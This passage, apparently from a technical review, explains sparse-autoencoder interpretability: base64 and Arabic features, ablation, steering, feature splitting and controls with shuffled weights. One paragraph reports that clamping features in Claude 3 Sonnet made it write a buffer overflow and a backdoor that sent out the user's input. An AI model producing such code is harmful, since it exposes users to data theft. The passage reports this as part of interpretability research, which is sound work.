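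The log ratio behind the base64 proxy roughly indicates how large the boost should be. In the earlier example, a two-character fragment that made up one in a million tokens had a log ratio of 5.5. If "fr" made up one in ten thousand, its ratio would be 0.9, and a two-letter word that made up 1% of all tokens would have a ratio of −3.7. So even an ideal base64 feature would have weights spread over a continuous range.

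Logit weights can overstate a feature's importance in three ways. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations. Other features may make the same tokens so unlikely that the boost doesn't matter. For example, a token with a probability of one in a billion is still negligible after a 7.4-fold increase. The linear approximation of layer normalisation may also be poor. Bricken and colleagues don't think any of these problems occurred here, because ablation confirmed the feature's effects.

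They also ran a broader test, since the four format features were hand-picked. A language model read a description of when a feature fires and judged whether the feature promotes particular tokens. Half of the tokens were ones it promotes, and the rest were random. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The link between when a feature fires and which tokens it promotes therefore extends beyond those four features, though it is far from perfect.

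### Ablation

Ablation means removing a feature and measuring how the predictions change. Bricken and colleagues ran the model on a whole passage up to the MLP, computed the feature's activation on each token, and subtracted its contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

They then ran the rest of the model and compared the log-probability of each actual token with and without the feature. Removing only the feature leaves everything else in the activation vector unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't cause the difference in log-probability.

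The feature's effect on predictions appears one token after its activation. If the feature is active on B in the sequence A, B, C, removing it changes the prediction of C. In a one-layer model, the activation on B affects only that prediction, because attention moves information between tokens before the MLP runs.

In one short passage, A/1/3450 was active on every token. Removing it made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens and better at predicting the full stop. The examples at different activation levels showed the same pattern, with larger effects where the feature was more active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Because probabilities sum to one, making Arabic tokens more likely has to make some other tokens less likely.

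Ablation can also show whether an apparent false positive helps the model's predictions. The DNA feature activates on the '- in 5'-TCT, which the DNA proxy rejects, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

Removing any active feature may make the model's predictions somewhat worse in general, so the test needs a comparison. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of toy models whose true features are known, divides the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others. If the ratio is near 1, the effect can't be distinguished from general damage. The Arabic result passes this test informally, because general damage would be unlikely to worsen predictions of the Arabic tokens while improving prediction of the full stop.

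A stricter control is to remove other features that are about equally active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of words, and the model had to find a set among distractors and give its label. Removing nine features that were active throughout the task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others, matched for how often and how strongly they fired, reduced it to 93.6% on average.

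A feature can be important even if removing it has little effect, because other features may do the same job. *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues that ablation understates a feature's role because a model reads the same information at several tokens, each with its own features, and can recover at one position what it lost at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that suppressing any one of three features in small chat models left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced the answers to placeholder text. Other features in A/1 also respond to base64, so removing A/1/2357 alone may understate how much the model relies on the group.

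### Fixing a feature at a high value

Ablation tests whether a feature helps where it is already active. Researchers also fix, or "pin", a feature at a high value and let the model generate text, to test whether the feature can produce the behaviour by itself.

Bricken and colleagues gave the model the prompt 1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10, which it would normally continue by counting. When they set A/1/3450 to its highest observed activation, the model produced Arabic script instead. They report that pinning other features, including the base64 feature, also produced text that matched their interpretation.

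This is strong evidence about the direction of the effect, since nothing in the prompt suggests Arabic. It is weaker evidence about how the feature works on ordinary text, where the Arabic feature would hardly ever reach its maximum in the middle of a list of numbers. Once the model has produced an Arabic token, other Arabic features can start to fire as they normally would on Arabic text, so the first few tokens are the clearest evidence of what the pinned feature does by itself.

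The result can depend on the strength and sign of the intervention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied features that seemed, from the text that activated them most strongly, to mark disclaimers in which a chatbot says it is an AI. Steering with these features made one model switch to a contemplative style and another switch to speaking as "we". The label described when the features fired but not all of their effects.

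In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a feature had the opposite sign to the concept it matched, and increasing it had a measured effect of exactly zero because the output layer's ReLU cut off the change. A researcher who tried only increasing it would have concluded that the feature did nothing. Random sampling can also mislead, and *Many Are My Names* accepts an effect only if it appears both when the model always picks its most likely token and when it samples at random.

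### Features that keep themselves active

Every feature in a one-layer model can be described by both what it responds to and what it predicts. For a context feature, the two are often the same. The base64 feature in A/0, the smallest dictionary, fires on base64 and raises the probability of tokens such as Qg and zA. If the model generates one of these, the token becomes part of the input and activates the feature again.

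A loop like this can produce a long string without counting its length. If each base64 token had a 99% chance of being followed by another, the average run would be 100 tokens. Bricken and colleagues compare these systems to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. In the smallest dictionary, they also found pairs of features that activate each other in turn.

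| Text | One feature | The other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE | A/0/207 fires on the capitals and predicts an underscore | A/0/358 fires on the underscore and predicts more capitals |
| Tamil letters split into two tokens | Fires on the first part and predicts the second | Fires on the second part and predicts the start of a new letter |
| Chinese, where only some characters are split | Fires on the first part of a split character and predicts the rest | Fires on the end of a split character or on a whole one, and predicts a new character or the first part of one |

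The Chinese pair shows that the features group tokens by what can follow them. A whole character and the second half of a split one have quite different bytes, but both complete a character, so the same tokens can follow either.

Generating HTML takes at least four features, which together can produce text such as an opening div tag, a line break, two tabs and an opening span tag. These four don't cover what follows an attribute such as href. In a much larger dictionary, a chain of features reproduces part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from common software licences that the model probably saw many times.

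These features interact only through the generated text. The model was trained to predict the next token of existing text, so it never had to learn to keep a loop going. The loops arise because more base64 usually follows base64, and more capitals usually follow an underscore in a capitalised name. The simple diagrams also depend on the dictionary being small. In larger dictionaries, each central feature splits into several, and the system becomes more complex.

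### Whether one neuron would have been enough

A year before the SAE study, some of the same researchers had found a single neuron for base64. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of the MLP to make neurons easier to interpret. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each value by its softmax, which is a share that depends on how large the value is compared with the others:

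$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

Large values suppress smaller ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the model to put a feature on one neuron instead of spreading it over many.

In a one-layer SoLU model, one neuron appeared to fire precisely on base64. Its logit weights made mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words more likely and common English words less likely. This neuron therefore also passed the first of the three tests, and its effect amounts to a rule that base64 is likely to follow base64.

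The ordinary one-layer model of 2023 has no such neuron. Its closest match for A/1/2357 is A/neurons/470, with a correlation of only 0.18. This neuron fires on a mix of text, and its effect on predictions is also mixed. It makes base64 tokens somewhat more likely, but its effect is much more focused on other tokens, such as the endings of file names.

The difference fits the purpose of SoLU, but the evidence for the SoLU neuron is weaker, and that neuron may be less specific than it looked. Bricken and colleagues checked A/neurons/470 over its whole range of activations, while Elhage and colleagues mostly judged neurons by their strongest activations and later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this approach. They also had to add an extra layer normalisation after SoLU to avoid losing performance. This can enlarge the values that SoLU had suppressed, so some features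 may have remained spread over several neurons.

Most features in ordinary one-layer models don't seem to correspond to just a few neurons. In an independent replication that appears alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found that one neuron largely accounted for the direction of 4% of features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread across more neurons.

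More recent work makes a better case for neurons, as long as they are studied in groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of either that could account for whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb. To test a set, they replaced the activation of everything outside it with an average and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. They also replaced the activations inside the set, to check that the preference disappeared.

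About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which made neurons as sparse a basis as SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap between the two by using the neurons' own activations, as Bricken and colleagues had, and a better method for estimating each neuron's importance. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, after $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ has mixed the neurons together, and needed sets about 100 times larger.

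This result is compatible with the findings on Arabic and base64, because a set of 200 neurons can control one behaviour even if most of them also take part in others. By this standard, the Arabic feature, spread over at least 27 neurons, would also count as sparse. Arora and colleagues didn't study text formats, so it remains open whether a group of neurons would mark base64 as well as an SAE feature does. They did find that, for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their examples.

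### Code features in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

Some features respond to elements of code syntax and, when displayed together, resemble syntax highlighting in a code editor. Features chosen for Python partly transfer to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. Other features respond to properties more abstract than the format. Feature 1M/1013764 fires on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid input to a function,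 so it seems to represent code errors in general.

To test the feature's effect, Templeton and colleagues split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. At every token, they set the feature to a chosen value in the reconstruction, left the error unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) still uses this procedure, known as clamping or steering.

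Clamping the code-error feature to a large positive value made the model respond to correct code with an invented error message. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model respond to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug. When the prompt also ended with an extra >>>, the marker for a new line of Python input, the model rewrote the code without the bug. Templeton and colleagues caution that this last result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

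Another feature, 1M/697189, represents functions that perform addition. It fires on the name "bar" if bar is defined to add two numbers, but not if bar multiplies them. It also fires if bar calls another function that adds. Clamping the feature on during code that involved no addition made the model respond as if the code performed addition. The feature therefore represents what a function does, which can't be determined from the function's name or the format of the text.

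Two further features made the model write less secure code. Clamping a feature for unsafe code to five times its maximum made the model write a buffer overflow (a bug that writes past the end of reserved memory) and fail to release memory. A feature for backdoors made it write a backdoor that opened a network port and sent out the user's input.

Templeton and colleagues compared steering with SAE features to steering with a simpler direction, made by subtracting the activations on one or two counterexamples from those on one or two examples. Both methods worked for two of the seven concepts tested, but only the SAE features worked for the other five, including code errors. The researchers note that a direction based on more examples might do as well or better.

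### What is harder to infer in a deeper model

In a deeper model, more attention and MLP layers follow the feature and can change its effect. Removing a feature still subtracts the same direction from the residual stream, scaled by the feature's activation, but Hoang and colleagues found that the resulting change in the logits rarely pointed the same way across contexts. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had effects that often varied in a few regular ways. Features used for copying or following rules in the prompt had much more scattered effects, as one would expect if the correct output changes each time.

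The study didn't include format features. A format feature that simply promotes base64 tokens might behave more like the factual features, but a researcher couldn't tell from its logit weights, which are the same in every context. In a deep model, the researcher would have to remove the feature in many different base64 passages and compare the effects.

Strong activation is also a poor guide to importance. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues removed each active feature in turn and found a correlation of 0.12 between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for California was among the five most important for the correct answer, Sacramento, but ranked 97th by activation. A feature that activates strongly throughout a base64 string may likewise have little effect on the model's answer.

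Attribution, an estimate that takes less compute, works much better. It multiplies the feature's activation by how sensitive the chosen logit is to a small change along the feature's direction. Its correlation with the ablation effects was about 0.8. Removing features one at a time requires a separate run for each, so researchers often use attribution first to choose which ones to remove.

Steering a deep model usually requires setting features to values outside their observed range. Templeton and colleagues typically had to do this to get interesting results, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's observed maximum. They suspect that related features normally fire together, so one feature has to be exaggerated to make up for the others. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Because steering usually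 relies on exaggerated values, a successful experiment shows what a feature can cause, but not how much it contributes at its normal strength.

A feature may also be spread over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. An SAE on the residual stream can combine the parts that earlier layers added, but it misses whatever later layers add. If a model built up its representation of base64 over ten layers, an SAE in the middle would find only part of it. If that part were removed, later layers could still restore some of what was lost.

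## Following a feature as the dictionary grows

Even within one layer, an SAE may represent base64 with several features, and the number depends on the size of the dictionary. For the same one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features has one for base64, a dictionary of 4,096 has three, and a dictionary of 16,384 has many more. As the dictionary grows, several narrower features replace a broad one, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*.

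### Matching features across dictionaries

To follow a feature, a researcher trains several SAEs on activations from the same layer and changes only the dictionary size. Runs A/0 to A/5 are one such series. The sparsity penalty λ has to stay the same because it also affects how many features an SAE uses.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures how the number of features in use changes with dictionary size in a toy network of 64 hidden neurons. The network learned three small tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. The dictionaries ranged from half as many features as neurons to 16 times as many. With the sparsity penalty λ at 0.1 or above, the number of features in use levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. With λ at 0.01, the number kept growing at every size tested. These values don't carry over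 to other models, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations.

The numbering of features in one dictionary has nothing to do with the numbering in another, so the next step is to find out which features belong together. Bricken and colleagues used *masked cosine similarity*. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the activations of two features on token $t$, and let $S_a$ be the set of tokens on which the first feature fires. Then

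$$c_a=\frac{\sum_{t\in S_a}a_t\,b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in S_a}a_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t\in S_a}b_t^2}}$$

The same calculation over the tokens on which the second feature fires gives $c_b$, and the similarity is the larger of the two.

Restricting the comparison to one feature's tokens (the "mask") matters because a narrow feature does not fire on most of the tokens where a broad one does. Suppose activations are either 0 or 1, and a broad feature fires on 100 base64 tokens and a digit feature on 16 of them. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 16/√(100 × 16), or 0.4. On the 16 digit tokens alone, both features always have an activation of 1, so the masked similarity is 1.

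For on/off features like these, the masked similarity is the square root of the fraction of the rarer feature's tokens on which the other feature also fires. Bricken and colleagues linked two features if the similarity was above about 0.4, so a link can mean that the broad feature fires on only about 16% of the narrow one's tokens. They chose the threshold to show some of the richness of the splitting while keeping the graph small enough to display. A link is a reason to compare two features, but it doesn't prove that one came from the other.

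The measure can also match unrelated features in two cases. A feature that is active on nearly all text will match almost any other feature, because it is active on that feature's tokens too. A feature that is active on only one token in the sample scores exactly 1 with any other feature active on that token. Bricken and colleagues left the rarest features out of this analysis, which removes most accidental matches of the second kind.

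The last step is to compare where the linked features fire and what they predict. If a broad feature has split, the narrower features should together cover most of its tokens. Their logit weights should also resemble the broad feature's, with differences that fit the narrower contexts.

### From one base64 feature to three

In the smallest dictionary, A/0/45 seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the larger A/1, three features seem to cover those tokens together, and all three predict plausible base64 tokens. The split doesn't separate base64 from hexadecimal, because hexadecimal already has its own feature in the smallest dictionary, A/0/119.

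| Feature | Dictionary size | Fires mainly on | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/0/45 | 512 | All base64 | None, as it is the only one |
| A/1/2357 | 4,096 | Letters in base64 | Digits remain likely |
| A/1/2364 | 4,096 | Digits in base64 | Much lower weights for digits |
| A/1/1544 | 4,096 | Base64 that encodes ASCII text | Not described separately |

The difference between the letter feature and the digit feature comes from the tokenizer, which never puts another digit after a single-digit token. In a random base64 string, this makes each of the 54 non-digit characters 64/54, or about 1.19, times as likely to come next. A model that takes this into account lowers its loss on that prediction by ln 1.19, or about 0.17 nats.

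A single base64 feature can't lower the weights of digits after a digit and leave them unchanged after a letter, because its activation scales all its logit weights together. With two features, the model can use one set of weights after letters and another after digits. The logit weights of A/1/2357 and A/1/2364 show this pattern. They favour largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives digits much lower weights.

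The third feature, A/1/1544, was harder to explain. The first clue was its particularly strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces, a common sequence in indented text. Eight random base64 characters would spell ICAgICAg only about once in 280 trillion tries. Bricken and colleagues therefore suspected that the feature responds to base64 that encodes ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation.

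To check this, they decoded the examples that activated each feature most strongly. An example may start in the middle of a group of four characters, and decoding from the wrong place produces nonsense. The string aGVsbG8g, for instance, encodes "hello" and a space, but only one of the four possible starting points reveals this:

```
start at    first group   bytes           printable characters
1st char    aGVs          104 101 108     h e l
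2nd char    GVsb           25  91  27     [
3rd char    VsbG           86 198 198     V
4th char    sbG8          177 177 188     none
```

For each example, the researchers selected the substring that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters, which gives random strings a better chance of looking like text. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable, so three random bytes are all printable about 5% of the time, and twelve are all printable about seven times in a million. The researchers used the same search for all three features, so comparing the features guards against such accidents. Only the top examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decode to ASCII.

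This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Arabic feature because it covers only the strongest activations. The strongest activations show what A/1/1544 responds to most, but not how often it fires on other base64 or misses encoded text. Whether the model has to decode a string to tell these two kinds of base64 apart is a separate question.

The finding also shows an advantage of looking at the dictionary before deciding what to search for. Encoded text and encoded random data use the same 64 characters, so the base64 proxy doesn't distinguish them. Bricken and colleagues didn't expect a feature that did, and found it only because they wanted to know why one format had three features.

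In A/1, no general base64 feature seems to remain alongside the narrower ones, although keeping one might be more natural. Dorrell (2026) opens *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* with this example and argues that the training objective rules out keeping the general feature, because in an optimal dictionary no feature is active only when another one is. The split therefore doesn't settle whether the narrower features are separate units in the model.

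### Similar directions, different encoders

The three base64 features in A/1 have similar decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues think this is mainly because the features have similar effects. The letter and digit features raise the probability of almost the same tokens, and similar predictions require similar neuron activations.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also used UMAP to plot the feature directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 in two dimensions, keeping similar directions close together. The base64 features and the Arabic features each formed a tight cluster. A researcher who has found one feature for a format can therefore look for related ones among its nearest neighbours.

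Similar directions make it harder for the encoder to tell the features apart. Suppose activation space has two dimensions, with the letter feature's direction at (1, 0) and the digit feature's at (0.8, 0.6). If the letter feature should have an activation of 5 on a letter token, the token's activation vector is (5, 0). If the encoder projects this vector onto the digit feature's direction, it gets 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the digit feature would fire strongly on a letter.

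The encoder can avoid this by using a different direction. If it uses (0, 1.67) for the digit feature, it gets 0 from the letter token. For a digit token with an activation of 5 and the vector (4, 3), it still gets 3 × 1.67, or about 5. The decoder direction remains (0.8, 0.6) because the SAE needs it to rebuild the activations.

The real base64 features have this kind of tilt, but less extreme than in the example. Removing all the overlap in two dimensions would make the two encoder vectors point largely away from each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.8, whereas the real vectors are still similar. The encoder's negative offset can suppress some of the remaining overlap, but it also lowers correct activations.

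Encoder and decoder vectors also differ in other SAEs. Neel Nanda, who replicated the one-layer study, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the same similarity in two public collections of SAEs. In Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. It was substantially lower in Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures don't show that the need to separate similar features causes the difference.

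Because of the tilt, comparing directions and comparing activations can link different features. The letter and digit features have similar directions, but their masked similarity should be low because they mostly fire on different tokens. Comparing directions is therefore a good way to find features that came from the same split, while masked similarity is better for linking each of them to the broader feature it replaced.

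### Features that split and merge

The base64 example looks like a family tree, in which one feature has three descendants and each of these may have more. The features for mathematical and scientific writing change in a more complicated way as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary has three features for technical text. One of them, A/0/341, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, but also fires on words such as "special" and "this" that come before similar noun phrases.

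In A/2, which has 16,384 features, narrower features distinguish between subjects, and their predictions become more specific:

| Feature | Context of "the" | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | Mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

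The finer dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", because slightly different noun phrases follow them. A feature can split by subject, word or both.

When Bricken and colleagues linked features by masked similarity, some features in a larger dictionary were linked to more than one feature in the smaller one. For instance, if the larger dictionary has a mathematical physics feature, some of its tokens might come from a broad mathematics feature and others from a broad physics feature. The larger dictionary would then combine parts of the two broad features as well as divide them.

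How tangled the graph looks depends partly on the threshold. Suppose a narrow feature takes half of its tokens from each of two broad features that never fire together. If activations are only on or off, its masked similarity with each is √0.5, or 0.71, so a threshold of 0.4 links it to both. With any threshold above 0.71, the narrow feature could have at most one such parent, and the graph would look like a tree. Real activations vary in strength and the broad features may overlap, so a higher threshold wouldn't necessarily remove every merger.

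This makes it difficult to count base64 features in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature that fires on random-looking strings in web addresses might take some tokens from the base64 feature and some from a URL feature. Whether it belongs to the base64 group would depend on the threshold, so "many more" may be the most precise description of A/2 one can give without first setting a rule.

Splitting also explains some features that look pointless in a small dictionary, such as the single-token feature for P. A model can learn which tokens usually follow P without using its MLP, so it isn't obvious why the MLP would represent P. Larger dictionaries have many P features, each of which responds to P in a different context and predicts different next tokens. The small dictionary apparently merged them into one. Bricken and colleagues found these narrower features by inspection, without relying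 on cosine similarity.

### Neurons that split as models grow

Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2022 without using an SAE. They compared neurons in SoLU models of different sizes and noticed that a single neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to correspond to several in a larger one. For example, where a small model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, a larger one had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Where a small model had a neuron for German words that look like English tokens, a larger one had neurons for particular German words, such as "die".

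The larger models also had separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and for the character "<" in Python, HTML or XML, and logs of internet chats. These neurons, like the digit feature for base64, respond to a token only in a certain context. The hexadecimal case is especially similar to the base64 one, because both start with a feature for the whole format and end with features for particular characters in it.

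However, a larger dictionary describes the same model in more detail, while a larger model is a different model with more neurons available for narrow distinctions. The 2022 result suggests that models can make such distinctions themselves, and that the SAE isn't always responsible for them. It doesn't show that a particular split in an SAE matches a distinction in the model.

The evidence is also informal, since Elhage and colleagues reported neuron splitting as a pattern they had noticed but not investigated in detail. The hexadecimal neuron in the small model may have responded to other things that its strongest activations didn't show. Neurons in separately trained models have no shared identity, so "splitting" here means that the neurons seem to have related functions.

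### Claude 3 Sonnet at three dictionary sizes

Templeton and colleagues found feature splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, by comparing the directions of features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in three dictionaries. The dictionary with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the dictionary with 4 million had two, and the dictionary with 34 million had eleven. The narrower features were still close to the original in direction and meaning.

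These dictionaries grew less than their sizes suggest. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the number of live features rose from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 12 million. The number of San Francisco features grew at a similar rate, from one to two and then eleven. This is only one example, but it suggests that researchers should compare dictionaries by their live features.

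A larger dictionary can add new features as well as split existing ones. The two larger dictionaries had a group of features for earthquakes, and none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them. A researcher who finds an additional feature for an encoding therefore has to check whether it matches a feature in the smaller dictionary. If it doesn't, the larger dictionary may represent something that the smaller one doesn't.

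Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how common the concept is. Templeton and colleagues tested this with the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. A dictionary had an even chance of having a feature for a name if the name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

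If the rule also applied to formats, the largest dictionary would have a roughly even chance of having a feature for a type of encoded text that makes up one in 12 million tokens. Whether it applies is uncertain, because the test used single words, while a base64 string consists of many tokens. A dictionary could also represent something it has no single feature for by combining other features. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

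### Evidence from public SAE collections

Researchers can use public collections of SAEs to see what happens as dictionaries grow, but an increase in splitting is hard to measure directly. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several.

The sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues provide indirect evidence. The decline they found between 65,000 and a million features also appeared in dictionaries of 4,000 to 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Sensitivity fell with dictionary size in all seven types of SAE they compared, including the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to avoid problems of this kind.

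Splitting could cause this decline. If a dictionary has several very similar features for base64, a new string written to resemble one feature's examples might activate another instead. The first feature would then get a lower sensitivity score, even though a similar feature activated. The results also show that, at a given dictionary size, SAEs with more features active per token have more sensitive features. This fits the explanation, because a token can then activate several related features at once.

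Another result counts against this explanation. In the dictionary with a million features, Tian and colleagues compared each feature's sensitivity with how similar its direction was to its nearest neighbour's. If neighbours often fired in a feature's place, features with very close neighbours should have been less sensitive, but the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06. Splitting may still contribute, since this comparison considers only the nearest direction, but we can't infer from the decline alone how much splitting occurs.

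### Scores that fall when features share the work

Splitting is a problem for anyone who scores features one at a time. A large dictionary may represent a format as well as a small one does, but each of its features covers less of the format.

Suppose one feature fires on all base64 tokens and nothing else, and in a larger dictionary three features split those tokens 70%, 20% and 10%. All three have perfect specificity, but their sensitivities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If activations are on or off, the correlation with a perfect proxy falls from 1 to about 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. The weakest feature could easily look like a failed base64 feature, although it fires on exactly its share of the tokens.

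Counting features with a fixed threshold can be misleading when features split. If a Thai feature split into twelve equally common ones, each would fire on about 8% of Thai tokens, below the 10% threshold that Andrylie and colleagues used. The count would miss all twelve, and the larger dictionary would seem to have lost its Thai feature.

The same problem may affect measurements based on weights. To estimate how many features have a specialised role in attention, Liu and Deng used only the weights to calculate how each feature would distribute its attention over all the features in the dictionary. They called a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), more than 95% of its attention went to just ten features. On average, 53.8% of features met this threshold in Gemma 2 9B, where each dictionary had 16,384 features, but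 only 9.8% did in Llama 3.1 8B, where each had 32,768.

Liu and Deng suggest feature splitting as one possible reason. Suppose a small dictionary represents a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with one feature, and a larger dictionary represents it with two features, whose decoder vectors are

$$\mathbf{d}_m=\alpha\mathbf{x},\qquad \mathbf{d}_n=(1-\alpha)\mathbf{x}$$

The score they use before comparing features is proportional to the decoder vector, so if the single feature had a score of $s$, the two new ones would have $\alpha s$ and $(1-\alpha)s$. With $\alpha=0.6$, a score of 10 would become 6 and 4, and both could fall below a threshold that the original feature had passed.

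This calculation leaves out the normalisation that their method applies to each decoder vector. Normalisation would restore both vectors to full length, and since they point the same way, both would get the full score again. The problem remains if the two features point in different directions. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to a vector along (1, 0), but each has a component of only 0.8 in that direction. If only that component affects the score, each feature gets 80% of the score that a single feature along (1, 0) would get.

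The difference between Gemma and Llama doesn't measure the size of this effect, because much else differs too. Liu and Deng note, for instance, that each feature in the larger dictionary competes with twice as many others. A fairer test would compare dictionaries of different sizes for the same model.

Ablation has a similar weakness. In the one-layer model, removing A/0/45 would change the prediction after every base64 token, but removing A/1/2364 would change only the predictions after digits. Averaged over a whole base64 string, the effect of removing A/1/2364 could look negligible even if it was strong wherever the feature fired. Averaging only over tokens where the feature is active would show that effect.

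To compare dictionaries fairly, a researcher can find all the features that match the original one and score them as a group. For detection, the group counts as active if any of its features fires. For ablation, the researcher subtracts all the features' contributions at once, and so would compare removing A/0/45 with removing A/1/2357, A/1/2364 and A/1/1544 together.

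## Ruling out the data and the training run as the source

A group of base64 features can appear in dictionaries of several sizes without being something the model learned. The features may reflect a regularity in the text that would appear in the activations of any network, trained or not. SAE training may also have produced them, either by chance in one run or as a regular side effect of the method. The output effects described earlier are evidence that the model uses a feature, and researchers have also developed a control for each of these alternative explanations.

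| Possible source | Control | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Regularities in the text | Randomise the model's weights and train an SAE on the new activations | The feature appears anyway |
| Chance in one model or its SAE | Train a second model and SAE from different random starts | The second model has no similar feature |
| Chance in one SAE run | Train another SAE on the same model | The second SAE has no similar feature |
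| A side effect of SAE training | Remove the feature's direction from the activations and retrain | A similar feature forms in another direction |

### A model with shuffled weights

To test how much of the features' clarity comes from the text, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained transformer, then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys what the model learned in training. The text stayed the same, so any clear feature that remained could not depend on that learning.

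Many of the resulting features fire on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. This makes sense because each token enters the model as a fixed vector, its embedding, and random weights transform that vector in much the same way each time. Other features fire on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for these, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

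The traces of code and LaTeX matter for format features. Even random attention mixes in some information from earlier tokens, and in the middle of a long base64 string those tokens are all base64. An untrained model's activations could therefore differ between base64 and English. A direct test would be to find the highest correlation between the base64 proxy and any feature of the shuffled model. If it were close to 0.38, the correlation for A/1/2357, then 0.38 would not be evidence of learning. Bricken and colleagues don't report the shuffled model's highest correlation.

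They did compare automated interpretability scores, for which a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples and then used it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than those in A/1. Many of them fired on one token even at their weakest activations, which makes them easy to describe. Among features that respond to more than one token, A/1's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

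However, in the earlier test of whether a language model can tell which tokens a feature promotes, accuracy fell from 74% for A/1 to 50%, the level of guessing, for the shuffled model. Shuffled output weights have no systematic relation to what activates a feature, so the text alone can't explain A/1's above-chance accuracy.

### Random transformers with more layers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 features active per token and 64 times as many features as dimensions. Each model came in five versions:

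| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | Random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced every weight matrix |
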